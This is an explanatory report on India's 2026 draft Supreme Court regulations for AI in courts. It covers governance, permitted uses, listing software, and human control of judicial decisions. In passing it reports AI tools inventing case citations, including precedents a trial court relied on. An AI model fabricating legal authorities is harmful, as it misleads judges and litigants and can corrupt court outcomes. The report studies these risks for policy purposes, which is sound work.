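# India's draft rules on the use of artificial intelligence in courts (2026)

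## What the draft is, who wrote it and where it stands

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* are 57 proposed rules on how courts, tribunals, lawyers and litigants in India may use AI. A committee of judges at the Supreme Court prepared them, and the Court published them for comment on 3 June 2026. They encourage courts to use AI for work such as translation, transcription, legal research and scheduling hearings, but require a human judge to make every decision in a case. As of 5 December 2026, they are still a draft and are not binding.

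Indian courts were using AI well before these rules were drafted. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, a commentary on the draft, lists transcripts of oral argument, machine translation of judgments, the SuSahayak chat assistant on the Supreme Court's website, and SUPACE, a portal meant to make the Court's work more efficient. The Court introduced all of them without a general framework. Judges had also begun to complain of citations to judgments that do not exist, which The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) gives as a reason for the rules.

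### The courts and the technology

The Supreme Court, in New Delhi, is India's highest court and hears appeals from the whole country. The High Courts are below it, and each serves a state or a group of states and territories. Most trials take place in the district courts under each High Court.

The Supreme Court can overturn a High Court's judgments but does not run it. Each High Court has its own chief justice and makes its own procedural rules. Articles 227 and 235 of the Constitution also give it superintendence and control over the district courts beneath it, as comments on the draft from Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi point out.

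Tribunals are partly outside this hierarchy. They are specialised bodies, created by statute, that each decide one class of dispute. The National Company Law Tribunal, for example, hears company and corporate insolvency cases. Tribunals also have their own rule-making powers. The draft covers all of these courts and tribunals, as well as statutory commissions that decide disputes, and calls each of them a "Court".

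Its definition of AI is also wide. Regulation 3 covers machine-based systems that learn from data and generate decisions, predictions and recommendations with some autonomy. General-purpose software is excluded unless it contains AI or depends on it. A word processor with a built-in AI writing assistant would therefore probably count as AI once a court uses it for court work.

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code using patterns it has learned from large amounts of existing material. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large collections of text to process and produce ordinary language. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and can translate, summarise and help with legal research.

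### The white paper of November 2025

The Supreme Court has its own policy unit. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Centre for Research and Planning* page, the Court set up the centre in 2015, and the centre's publications for November 2025 include a white paper on AI and the judiciary. The paper has eight authors. Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *White Paper on AI*, surveyed how courts in other countries use and regulate AI, from Brazil and Singapore to China and the United Kingdom, and then described the tools in use in India. They identified six risks:

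- overreliance on outputs that nobody has checked
- invented cases and citations
- tampered evidence and deepfakes
- bias and discrimination
- infringement of intellectual property
- breaches of confidentiality and privacy

The white paper recommended that courts set up AI ethics committees, build tools in-house, adopt a written policy, require disclosure of AI use and train their staff. Most of these recommendations appear in the draft in some form. Neither the draft nor the accompanying notice cites the white paper, but it probably influenced the draft, since both documents came out of the same institution within seven months.

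The drafters were keener on AI in general than the Court's researchers had been, but stricter about at least one use of it. Bhaskar and colleagues held that AI may serve routine administrative functions that "support but do not influence substantive judicial decision-making". Regulation 16 of the draft, however, creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and regulation 26 would have a committee develop AI tools "to assist in adjudication". The white paper called for caution in scoring defendants for their risk of reoffending, whereas the draft forbids the practice.

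### The committee behind the draft

In early December 2025, Law Minister Arjun Ram Meghwal told Parliament that courts were using AI only in pilot projects and that no formal policy existed, according to The Tribune's *AI use in courts at pilot stage, no formal policy yet*. At about the same time, Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi heard a petition seeking regulation of AI in the judicial system. The Chief Justice replied that judges were being very careful and that AI would not overpower judicial decision-making, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court assures Judges exercising “Utmost Caution” on use of AI* (2025).

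On 10 December 2025 the Chief Justice reconstituted the Supreme Court AI Committee, that is, he gave an existing committee a new membership. The Court's statement, which the PTI news agency quoted in The Week's *CJI Surya Kant reconstitutes AI committee of SC* (2025), names five judges:

- Supreme Court: Justice P.S. Narasimha, as chair
- Madhya Pradesh High Court: its Chief Justice, Sanjeev Sachdeva
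- Kerala High Court: Justice Raja Vijayaraghavan V
- Punjab and Haryana High Court: Justice Anoop Chitkara
- Karnataka High Court: Justice Suraj Govindaraj

NDTV's *Chief Justice Surya Kant Reconstitutes Supreme Court AI Committee* also reports that Anupam Patra, a registrar for technology at the Supreme Court, is the committee's member-secretary and convenor, and that Ashish J. Shiradhonkar of the Court's eCommittee, which runs its computerisation programme, attends as a special invitee. The committee's task is to guide and oversee the adoption, development and deployment of AI tools in the Supreme Court and the courts below it.

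Other reports give a different membership. The state broadcaster's *Supreme Court reconstitutes AI Committee* (News On AIR, 2025) describes a four-member committee, probably leaving out the chair. A July 2026 report by the legal news site LiveLaw differs more, attributing the draft to a committee of three Supreme Court judges, Narasimha, K.V. Viswanathan and Joymalya Bagchi. The Supreme Court of India's *Committees* page lists those three as the members of two other bodies, the Technology Supervisory Committee (from 8 December 2025) and a committee on managing the Court's caseload. The page does not list the AI Committee, which may explain the confusion.

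LiveLaw had itself named the five judges in December 2025, in *CJI Surya Kant Reconstitutes Supreme Court's Artificial Intelligence Committee*. The Wire's *Supreme Court Committee Proposes Complete Ban on AI Use* named the same five when the draft came out in June. The official statement and the June report agree, so the five-judge list is the one to rely on.

The Court's notice describes the text as a preliminary draft, prepared "under the aegis of" the committee after deliberation and consultation. It does not name the drafters or the people they consulted.

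The draft would also change the committee that produced it. Regulation 33 requires an AI Committee in the Supreme Court and in every High Court. A judge of that court with at least five years' standing would chair each committee, and at least two other judges of the same court would be members. The present committee has only one Supreme Court judge, so the Chief Justice of India would apparently have to appoint at least two more if the rules took effect as they stand.

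### Publication and contents

The draft was released on 3 June 2026. The notice bears that date, and Bakshi (2026) reported the publication late that evening in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*. On 24 November, a feature on AI in Indian courts in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) presented the draft as if it were new, and some readers have wrongly dated it to that month.

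The 57 regulations fall into ten chapters.

| Chapter | Regulations | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| I. Preliminary | 1–3 | Sets out how the rules would start, which bodies they cover and what the terms mean |
| II. General principles | 4–17 | Puts AI under human judgment, makes officers accountable for decisions they take with its help, and favours responsible adoption |
| III. Permissible and prohibited uses | 18–21 | Lists eleven permitted uses, as examples, and nine prohibited ones |
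| IV. Policy making and institutions | 22–34 | Creates the Apex Body (a permanent national body at the Supreme Court), its five committees, a research centre, and an AI Committee and AI Secretariat for each High Court and the Supreme Court |
| V. Oversight, audits and incidents | 35–45 | Requires assessment before approval, yearly audits, registers, incident records and disclosure of AI use |
| VI. Procurement and private companies | 46 | Sets conditions for contracts with suppliers |
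| VII. Data protection and cyber security | 47–48 | Restricts transfers of sensitive case data to outside systems |
| VIII. Training and best practices | 49–51 | Provides for the training of judges, lawyers and court staff |
| IX. Grievances and remedies | 52–53 | Lets a party whom a prohibited use has harmed apply to the court concerned |
| X. Miscellaneous | 54–57 | Ranks the rules below other laws, lets a chief justice relax most of them, and provides for review |

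The chapter titles do not reliably show where a given duty is. Regulation 43, which contains rules for court filings, is in the chapter on audits and incidents. The definition of generative AI in regulation 3 also prohibits anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified.

The preliminary draft also has gaps and inconsistencies. Regulation 43 relies on two forms, one for lawyers and parties who have used AI (Annexure I) and one for courts that have done so (Annexure II), but the published file ends after regulation 57 and includes neither. Regulations 34 and 46 both provide a fast-track approval for simple administrative tools, but only regulation 46 sets a time limit, of thirty days. Regulation 46 also calls for special documentation from suppliers for "High-Risk AI Tools", which the draft does not define.

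### The consultation

The Court first allowed 17 days for comments, until 20 June. On 16 June a second notice, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), moved the deadline to 15 July. The Court cited the response so far and stakeholders' requests for more time. The extension brought the comment period to six weeks for a draft that would cover every court in the country. The Allahabad, Calcutta and Gujarat High Courts posted copies of the Court's notices on their websites.

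SFLC.in, a digital rights group, welcomed the attempt at a comprehensive framework in its *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026), submitted on the last day of the comment period.

An AI sub-committee of the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the only lawyers who may file cases in the Supreme Court, reviewed the draft clause by clause. Its leaders presented the resulting report to Justice Narasimha in July. LiveLaw reported on 18 July that he had promised extensive deliberation on it "in the coming weeks".

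SCAORA welcomed the attempt to regulate AI but asked for a slower start. It wants AI kept out of functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards exist, and it wants the Court to audit the tools it already uses before the new framework begins. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports two further requests that concern the association's own members. SCAORA asked the Court to drop lawyers' duty to declare their use of AI and to give the association's president or a nominee a seat on the Apex Body. SCAORA's members file every case in the Supreme Court, so they know better than most how a new form would work at the filing counter, but they would also have to fill it in themselves.

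### Where the draft stands in December 2026

Nothing public shows that the deliberation has produced a new text. None of the latest items on the Supreme Court of India's *Press Release* page, which run past the middle of October 2026, announces AI rules. That is weak evidence by itself, because the Court released the June draft as a notice and the page does not carry notices. But no revised version or official notification of the rules appears to have been published elsewhere either, and Jagran was still calling them a draft in late November.

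Until that changes, the older law applies. Under the Advocates Act, 1961 and the Supreme Court Rules, 2013, advocates are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, as SCAORA stressed in its comments. Some courts also have their own AI rules. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy for the district courts under its control, which according to JNU is the only Indian precedent for the draft.

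Even a final text would not take effect everywhere at once. Under regulation 1, the Chief Justice of India would set the starting date for the Supreme Court by notification in the Official Gazette. For each High Court, and the courts, tribunals and commissions within its jurisdiction, that High Court's chief justice would set the date by notification. Different provisions could also start on different days, so the same rule might apply in Karnataka but not in Kerala. SCAORA and The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026) both raise a separate objection, that the draft names no constitutional authority for itself.

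Once the rules take effect, the bodies that approve AI systems would have six months to prescribe a standard format for the assessment required before any approval. The AI Secretariats would have a year to review the tools already in use.

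## Court administration and the deciding of cases

The draft divides court work into adjudicatory functions, which apply law to facts to settle someone's rights, and administrative functions, which cover all other court work. AI tools for administrative work would face fewer checks. The distinction is clear for most tasks, but it classifies scheduling cases and checking new filings as administrative, and a mistake in either can keep a person in jail.

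### The two definitions

Regulation 3 of the Supreme Court of India's draft defines an adjudicatory function as one that "directly involves the application of law to facts" to determine a party's rights, liabilities, status or obligations. Its examples include hearing and disposing of suits, appeals and applications, recording evidence, and pronouncing judgments and sentences.

All other functions are administrative. They include registering cases, preparing the cause list (the cases to be heard on a given day), scheduling, issuing summonses, keeping records and "defect scrutiny", in which court staff check whether a new filing meets the formal requirements.

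The word "directly" matters a great deal. A judge who refuses bail directly determines a right, but an official who lists a bail application for Friday instead of Tuesday does not, even though the delay may keep the applicant in jail for three more days.

Other tasks are harder to classify. Software that transcribes testimony is probably assisting an adjudicatory function, even though transcription sounds clerical, because recording evidence is one of the adjudicatory examples. Judges can also disagree about where the line falls. In November 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court proposed round-the-clock AI courts for divorces by mutual consent, calling such cases "completely non-adjudicatory exercises" (Roy, *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*). They would almost certainly be adjudicatory under regulation 3, because a divorce changes both spouses'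 legal status even when neither contests it.

### What depends on the classification

Regulation 8 requires reasonable care to verify an AI output before a court uses it. If a tool does only administrative work, the AI Secretariat, the office that would supervise AI in each court, can certify it as reliable, and staff then no longer have to verify each output before using it. Fast-track approval is open only to administrative tools that do not involve parties' personal data, do not affect adjudicatory functions and resemble a tool that already has approval.

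Listing software that sorts bail petitions handles the names of the accused and the allegations against them, so it would probably need full approval. However, the exemption from verification has no condition about personal data or effects on a case. Once the software had its certificate, it could sort petitions without anyone checking each result.

Regulation 12, however, requires stronger safeguards wherever AI poses a higher risk to personal liberty or any lawful right, including in administrative work. These safeguards include independent oversight and a human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must review the output and make the final decision. A tool for ranking bail petitions could therefore need human review under regulation 12 but be exempt from verification under regulation 8. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. Regulation 12 is probably the better guide because it deals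 specifically with risks to liberty, but an overworked registry would have reason to prefer the exemption, since it requires less checking.

### The permitted uses

Under regulation 18, the Appropriate Authority (the Apex Body at the Supreme Court and the AI Committee elsewhere) decides in which areas of their work courts may use AI. Every use listed in regulation 19 needs prior written approval, and nominated officers must supervise the tool and verify its work. Some uses also have their own checks.

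| Purpose | What AI may do | Additional human check |
|---|---|---|
| Listing and case management | Find defects in filings, prepare cause lists, schedule hearings, prioritise cases, manage records, help allocate "judicial resources" | None |
| Standard documents | Generate notices, summonses and administrative forms | None |
| Transcription | Transcribe court proceedings | A Designated Officer reviews the transcript and certifies its accuracy |
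| Translation | Translate judgments, orders, pleadings and other legal documents | A person verifies accuracy and fidelity to the original |
| Legal research | Find precedents, verify citations, summarise documents | None |
| Help for litigants | Answer questions about court services and procedure through chatbots | People oversee how the chatbot functions |
| Accessibility | Convert speech to text, text to speech or text to Braille | None |
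| Fraud detection | Check whether documents are authentic in administrative processes | A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it |
| Anonymisation | Remove identifying details from judgments and records before publication | None |
| Court statistics | Monitor backlogs and assess courts' performance | None |

A Designated Officer is a judicial officer or other court officer whom the Appropriate Authority makes responsible for a particular tool. The officer who certifies a transcript therefore does not have to be the judge who heard the case.

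In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, JNU's submission, Mishra, Narain and colleagues object that regulation 19 does not sort these uses by the draft's own distinction. They regard verifying citations, summarising documents and parts of legal research as adjudicatory, but the regulation lists them alongside clerical tasks. They also criticise the draft for requiring human oversight of chatbots but not of legal research. This criticism is overstated, because the opening words of regulation 19 require supervision and verification for every use. But they are right that the draft sets no standard or deadline for this oversight.

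The draft rules do not match the additional checks to the seriousness of the possible harm. A person must review any software finding that a document may be forged before anyone acts on it. Regulation 19 has no equivalent rule for petitions that software flags as defective, though the flag may stop a petition from reaching a judge. Anonymisation has no specific check either, though a single missed name could identify a witness to anyone who reads the published judgment.

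Listed and unlisted uses both need prior written approval, so the list restricts very little by itself. It mainly affects when the Appropriate Authority must give reasons. The authority must record its reasons for granting or refusing an unlisted use, but under the presumption in favour of AI in regulation 16, it has to give written reasons for a listed use only if it refuses or restricts the tool.

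### The tools in use and the evidence on them

Indian courts already use or are testing AI for many of these purposes. Official accounts describe what the tools do and sometimes how much they have produced, but there is little public evidence of the tools' accuracy.

Translation has the largest output. SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software) translates the Supreme Court's judgments from English. Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government account from February, says it translates them into 18 languages and that committees at the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee translation quality. A year earlier, the government told Parliament that the Court's online portal held 36,335 judgments in Hindi and 45,859 in other Indian languages, according to Lokmat Times' *45,859 SC judgments translated in vernacular languages* (2025). The 45,859 are probably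 translations rather than separate judgments, since one judgment can appear in several languages.

Those figures measure quantity. On quality, ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*, from an earlier stage of the project, reports only that registry officials were testing the tools with a target of at least 90 per cent accuracy. Even a tool that met this target would need careful checking, since one wrong sentence in ten could badly mislead a litigant.

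The Supreme Court also uses speech recognition to transcribe oral arguments in near real time. It began with Constitution Benches, the panels of five or more judges that hear major constitutional questions, and is gradually extending the system to ordinary hearing days. People check the final transcript, according to the Press Information Bureau.

Kerala has gone further by requiring its trial courts to record witness statements with Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool. This use of AI bears much more directly on the decision in a case than transcribing lawyers' arguments does, because judges rely on the written record of the evidence, and appeal judges usually never hear the witness in person. If the tool drops "not" from an answer and nobody notices, the error changes the evidence. The draft would require a Designated Officer to certify each transcript.

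SUPACE, a tool meant to help judges find precedents and work through the facts of a case, is experimental and not yet deployed for regular judicial use, according to the government's February account. SCAORA and Supreme Court Observer, however, both list it among the tools already in use.

Another tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), analyses documents and extracts legal references for judges. Digital Courts 2.1 combines case files with dictation and translation for judges writing orders. Both were still in pilot testing when the law minister answered a question in Parliament on 31 July 2026, according to the IANS news agency's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). The minister said the budget for AI and other new technology in the current phase of the courts' computerisation programme was 53.57 crore rupees (about 536 million). That is less than 1 per cent of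 the phase's 7,210 crore rupee budget.

SuSahayak, the website assistant, does a simpler job. The Court announced it on 11 May 2026, about three weeks before it published the draft. Visitors can use it to find case status, cause lists, orders and judgments by case number or party name, according to SCC Online's *Supreme Court launches Su-Sahayak Chatbot*. A wrong answer might make someone miss a hearing, but users who think to check can find the official record on the same website.

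The tool that matters most for access to a judge checks new petitions and their attachments for formatting problems, missing information and breaches of the filing rules. The Supreme Court's registry built it with the engineering institute IIT Madras. By March 2025 the registry had given 200 Advocates-on-Record access to a prototype and asked for feedback, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament. In February 2026 the system was still a pilot. The government said its aim was to detect defects early and have them corrected faster, not to accept filings automatically.

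The government says these tools save time and improve accuracy, but its February account contains no error rates or measurements of time saved. Mishra and colleagues found no published assessment of whether SUVAS, SUPACE and other court tools had met their objectives, how often they made errors, or what incidents they had caused. The draft rules might not fill this gap, because their one-year review of existing tools covers only compliance with the rules, and a translation tool could comply and still translate badly. Mishra and colleagues therefore want an independent evaluation of the tools' results before courts continue to use them, or as a condition of using them.

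### Urgent petitions and defective filings

Suppose the police are holding a man without lawful grounds. His family files a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to make the authorities justify the detention. Software assigns the petition a low priority, or marks it as defective for lacking a document that is actually attached. No court has ruled against him, but he remains in custody until someone corrects the mistake.

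Since 1 December 2025, the Supreme Court has listed urgent new cases within two working days. These are bail, death penalty, habeas corpus, eviction and demolition cases, and others that need urgent interim relief. The two days begin only once the registry has verified the case and the lawyers have cured any defects, according to SCC Online's *Automatic listing of urgent cases*. Other cases wait for a fixed Monday or Friday.

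The Court calls this system automatic, and the Supreme Court of India's *Daily Cause List* (2026) for 30 April tells lawyers there is "no need to mention the case before the court". Automatic listing does not require AI, since a fixed rule can assign a date to each category. But if AI tools decided which category a petition belonged to, or whether it had a defect, their errors would directly affect these deadlines.

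A habeas corpus petition that the registry verifies on a Friday afternoon should reach a bench by Tuesday, but if software has classified it as an ordinary case, it will wait until the following Friday. A wrongly flagged defect is worse, because the two days allowed for listing do not begin until someone clears it. The Court has also stopped hearing oral requests for early listing in the urgent categories. This saves time when the system works, but it may also have removed the quickest way for a lawyer to alert a judge to a mistake.

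According to LiveLaw, SCAORA argued that listing urgent matters and identifying defects can substantially affect litigants' rights, even though the draft classes both as administrative. The association also expects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because judges and court staff have heavy workloads. It therefore wants to restrict AI even in administrative work that materially influences the outcome of a case.

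Yogesh D.'s post *Beyond Efficiency* (2026) raises similar concerns about defect detection and the prioritisation of cases, warning that biased training data and rigid software could delay the registration of cases and reproduce existing disparities. In Supreme Court Observer's *The Master and the machine*, Advocate-on-Record Malak Bhatt explained how this might happen. A system that relies on structured information, such as subject categories and complete paperwork, may give a low priority to vulnerable litigants whose first filings contain few documents. A prisoner who cannot afford a lawyer is a likely example, and may also have the most urgent case.

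All of this is a forecast. The defect tool is a pilot, and there are no public figures on how often the tool or human staff flag a sound petition. Without both figures, nobody can tell whether the software would increase or reduce wrongful delays. SCAORA's objection to the draft's categories does not depend on those figures. A listing error has the same consequences whether a clerk or a program makes it, and the draft grants its exemption from verification without regard to them.

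### The master of the roster

Listing also involves choosing the judges. The Supreme Court usually sits in benches of two or three judges, so several benches can sit on the same day, and the choice of bench can affect the result. In an order of 10 November, the Supreme Court of India (2017) held that the Chief Justice is the "master of the roster" and alone has the power to form benches and allocate cases to them. When deciding cases, the Chief Justice has no more authority than the other judges.

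The Chief Justice holds this power by long-standing convention, which the Supreme Court Rules now embody, as the Supreme Court of India recognised in *Shanti Bhushan v. Union of India* (2018). The Constitution does not expressly grant the power.

The Chief Justice's power to assign cases is still controversial. In October 2026 Justice A.S. Oka, a former judge of the Court, called for a roster that rules out manual intervention by the Chief Justice (Bakshi 2026, *Supreme Court Needs Proper Roster Ruling Out Manual Intervention Of CJI*). He argued that a roster is not proper if the same category of case can go to several benches. The next month, Hindustan Times' *Two cases moved from judge's bench* (2026) used the transfer of two cases to explain the Chief Justice's power.

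In March, Goreja (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to deploy AI system for case listing, bench allocation* that Chief Justice Surya Kant had decided to use AI to list cases and allocate them to benches after an internal inquiry found problems in the registry. The information came from unnamed sources of the legal news site Bar and Bench. A bench led by the Chief Justice had noticed that the registry had listed a challenge to an Uttar Pradesh law on organised crime, although a three-judge bench had dismissed a similar petition in 2022. Software that compared new petitions with old ones might well have caught the similarity.

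The Court does not appear to have announced that the system is in operation. Republic World's *SC To Use AI For Case Listing, Bench Allocation* described it as "removing human intervention from the process". If that is accurate, the system would conflict with the draft published three months later, because regulation 19 requires officers to supervise listing tools and regulation 16 forbids AI to replace humans in decision-making. It is also unclear whether the draft's list of permitted uses covers choosing the judges for a case. The nearest item is "judicial resource allocation", which could mean assigning cases to benches or only sharing out staff and courtrooms. SCAORA has asked for a definition, according to Bar and Bench.

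### The case for uniform scrutiny

Supporters of using AI in listing point to faults in the present system. More than 93,000 cases were pending in the Supreme Court in March 2026, and most lawyers still find its listing unpredictable, according to Supreme Court Observer. Eklavya Dwivedi, another Advocate-on-Record, told the publication that the Chief Justice's "unilateral and unchecked power" leaves the allocation of cases opaque. Dwivedi argued that software would at least examine every filing by the same criteria, and foresaw no danger in using AI for listing.

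Dwivedi cautioned that software can assess only what the pleadings contain, and lawyers write pleadings to favour their clients. Courts might therefore have to order parties to pay costs for inaccurate claims of urgency. Mahfooz A. Nazki, also an Advocate-on-Record, expects lawyers to learn which keywords and document structures get a case listed sooner and to draft accordingly. This could hurt litigants who represent themselves or whose lawyers do not know these techniques. Nazki still regards AI as an improvement to a listing process that is already automated, but would confine its use to the initial stage.

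Justice Bagchi would give AI a larger role. In the November speech he proposed that software, not judges, decide requests for an early hearing in the Supreme Court and the High Courts, using factors such as the age of the case and whether it involves women. "This should be completely taken away from the human agency," he said. He pointed to a national backlog of more than 50 million cases. The current draft would probably not allow this. Even if such a request counts as scheduling and not as an "application" in the adjudicatory sense, regulation 16 still requires a person to make the decision.

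The argument for uniformity is strongest for deciding which judges hear a case. The main complaint there is that one person has too much discretion. A fixed rule, or a random draw among the benches that hear that category of case, would limit that discretion without AI. But officials need some discretion to judge urgency, because two bail petitions may look alike on paper even though one applicant is seriously ill and should be heard first.

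Software that treats cases uniformly may also lack transparency. If nobody outside the registry can examine its criteria, a litigant knows only that it applied the same hidden criteria to everyone. *Supreme Court Rejects PIL Seeking Access To Source Code* (Jain, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Court, citing security and privacy, refused to hear a petition for citizens' access to study the software behind its case management system. The draft would require courts to inform the parties when AI materially assists case management in a way that may affect their proceedings, but the notice need not explain why one case came before another.

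Bhatt proposes that a designated authority hear requests for urgent listing and record reasons for each decision, which would be more practical for a litigant than access to source code. The draft contains no such procedure. The remedy in regulation 52 covers only prohibited uses of AI, and ranking cases is a permitted use. If an approved and explainable tool ranked a prisoner's petition too low, the prisoner would therefore have to find a remedy in other law.

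## Human control of judicial decisions

The draft leaves every judicial decision to a human judge, but it forbids only those decisions that rest on AI alone. A judge who checked an AI-written judgment against the case file could probably adopt it. Signing it after only a glance would break the rules, but the court would be unlikely to notice. In experiments, people caught many AI errors but were less likely to correct them when that took extra effort.

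### The main provisions

Regulation 4 of the Supreme Court of India's draft sets out the general principle of human primacy. The use of AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". AI systems may only assist judges, and judicial officers alone have the final power to determine "matters of law, fact and justice".

Regulation 20 contains two related prohibitions, which no authority may relax:

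- **Clause (b):** No court may reach a judicial outcome by algorithmic decision-making "alone", or base one "solely" on information or analysis that AI has generated. An outcome can be a judgment, an order or a single finding of fact or law. A human judge must be the "determinative authority".
- **Clause (c):** No AI system may adjudicate or sentence "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop". Any AI output on these questions is only advice, and a judge must evaluate it independently.

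The draft defines human-in-the-loop as mandatory human "review, supervision and verification" of AI outputs, with a human always making the final decision and bearing responsibility for it. The definition does not require that human to be a judge, so a clerk could carry out the review, but clause (c) would still require the judge's own evaluation.

Regulation 40 gives the officer whom a court nominates to supervise an AI system "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" its output in matters under that officer's charge. This officer may be a registrar rather than the judge hearing the case, so a judge's freedom to reject an output comes mainly from regulation 4. Regulation 40 does not require reasons for accepting or rejecting an output. Accepting is usually much less work, since a judge who rejects an AI draft has to write another one.

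### What "alone", "solely" and "without" leave open

The draft allows AI to contribute to judgments and sentences, as long as it is not the only basis for them. Some press reports describe a broader ban than the draft contains. The Pioneer, for example, reported that regulation 20 strictly forbids using AI to reach judgments and sentences.

The draft does not specify how much a human must contribute. It defines algorithmic decision-making as using an algorithm's output, in whole or in part, to "inform, recommend, or arrive at a decision". This covers even a judge who reads a list of precedents ranked by software, so without the word "alone", clause (b) would ban ordinary legal research. But "alone" is a very weak limit, because taken literally it would exempt any outcome to which a human had contributed anything at all.

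The remaining wording of the two clauses supports a stricter reading. A judge who has not considered a case can hardly be the "determinative authority" in it, and requiring independent evaluation would be pointless if a signature were enough. But the draft does not define independent evaluation, so it is unclear whether a judge must read the pleadings and evidence or may rely on the AI system's account of them.

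Clause (c) forbids AI to "perform the function of adjudication or sentencing" without a human in the loop, which implies that AI may perform that function if a human is in the loop. That reading conflicts with regulation 4, which confines AI to assistance, and with regulation 16, which forbids AI to replace humans in decision-making.

The draft also calls for more AI tools to assist in adjudication. Regulation 26 gives the Apex Body's Judicial Committee the task of developing and deploying them, and regulation 29 gives its Case and Data Management Committee a similar task. Neither regulation defines assistance, which could mean finding relevant precedents, or proposing a ruling and writing the reasons for it. Regulation 16 bans tools that predict the outcome of a dispute, but the ban may not cover tools that recommend one.

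Regulation 19 does not list writing judgments among the permitted uses of AI, although the draft's definition of court work includes "drafting". Bar and Bench reported that the draft permits drafting assistance, but the list allows AI to generate only notices, summonses and other standard forms. A tool that drafts judgments would therefore need specific written approval, which regulation 20 does not prevent the Appropriate Authority from granting.

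### Three judges

Suppose three judges each have to decide an appeal about a disputed land sale, with a 600-page file. The first asks an AI tool to summarise the file and then writes the judgment. The second asks the tool for a complete judgment, reads it and adopts it. The third asks for a complete judgment and signs it after a glance. The Appropriate Authority has approved the tool for all of these purposes.

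| What the judge does | Does the draft forbid it? | Could anyone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a summary, then writes the judgment | No, unless a finding rests only on the summary | Only if the summary contains an error that someone notices |
| Adopts an AI-written judgment after reading it | Probably not, if the judge also checks it against the file | Rarely, because a judgment does not show what the judge read |
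| Signs an AI-written judgment after a glance | Yes | Rarely, unless the judgment contains an obvious mistake |

Regulation 19 expressly permits summaries, but relying on one can still breach clause (b), which covers individual findings. If a summary states that the buyer paid in full, and the judge accepts this without checking the receipts, that finding of fact rests solely on AI-generated information. This could break the rule even if the judge wrote every word of the judgment.

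The responsible officer may waive the duty of verification in regulation 8 if they give written reasons. A judge should not be able to use this exception for a proposed ruling or sentence, because the human-in-the-loop requirement includes verification and no one may relax regulation 20. It is less clear whether a judge could use it for a summary.

The judge who adopts the AI's draft judgment would probably be evaluating the case independently if they checked the draft against the important documents and tested its reasoning. Reading only the draft, however carefully, would not count as independent evaluation, since the judge would have nothing to compare it with. But this judge has probably also heard the lawyers argue the appeal, which makes it harder to show that the decision rested solely on AI.

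A judge who signs an AI-generated draft after a glance has not verified it, so there is no human in the loop as the draft rules define the term. The judge could reply that the text matched a view they had formed at the hearing, which would be difficult to disprove.

Two judges might sign identical AI-written judgments after reading them with different degrees of care. Software that detects AI-generated writing would not reveal that difference, and neither would the draft's requirement that courts declare their own use of AI. The audits in regulation 38 examine AI systems, and the draft does not require courts to keep a judge's prompts, earlier versions of a judgment or records of what the judge opened.

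A precedent invented by AI is much easier to spot than a mistake in weighing evidence. Chambers and Partners describe *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated. If an AI draft instead gave too little weight to a witness, the mistake would look like an ordinary judicial error, and an appeal court might correct it without learning that AI was involved.

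Even a party with good grounds for suspicion would struggle to use the draft's remedies. Under regulation 52, the party would have to apply to the court where the AI system was used, and the same judge might hear the application. Regulation 21 requires every violation to be reported to the AI Secretariat but does not specify who must report it, and the judge may be the only person who knows about it. After an enquiry, the AI Committee could order remedial measures, but the only one the regulation mentions is suspending the AI system.

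### The Kerala policy and the UNESCO guidelines

The Kerala High Court's policy for its district courts is stricter. It bars generative AI for decision-making or legal reasoning but permits administrative and translation uses if people verify the results, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A district judge in Kerala who adopted an AI-written judgment would break the policy even after checking every page. This test is simpler because it depends on whether the judge used the tool, not how well the judge read its output, but it also rules out uses that might help a careful judge.

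UNESCO published guidelines for courts in December 2025. Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) lists human oversight among their fifteen principles. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes their purpose as supporting "human-led justice". Under both the draft and the guidelines, AI should assist judges and people should oversee it. The guidelines are advice for courts in any country, whereas the draft would make some uses of AI a breach of court rules.

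The legal site Practice Source sums up UNESCO's message as a rule that AI "must never replace judicial reasoning or human judgment". The wording is a commentator's, but it shows what a stricter standard than the draft rules might look like. The ban on replacement in regulation 16 mentions only decision-making. A judge who adopts a draft written by AI has let AI do much of the reasoning, even if the outcome does not rest on AI alone.

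Any strict rule would have to change existing habits. The consultation version of UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 44 per cent of the judicial operators questioned used tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9 per cent said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training.

### The argument for a human judge

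The draft does not argue for human primacy at length, but its rules suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Only a duly appointed judge has the legal authority to decide a case.
2. The decision must be independent of outside influence.
3. The parties must receive reasons that they can examine and challenge.
4. Someone must be accountable if the decision is wrong.

A human should make judicial decisions because an AI system holds no judicial office, may be influenced in ways the judge cannot see, cannot reliably explain its outputs and cannot be held to account.

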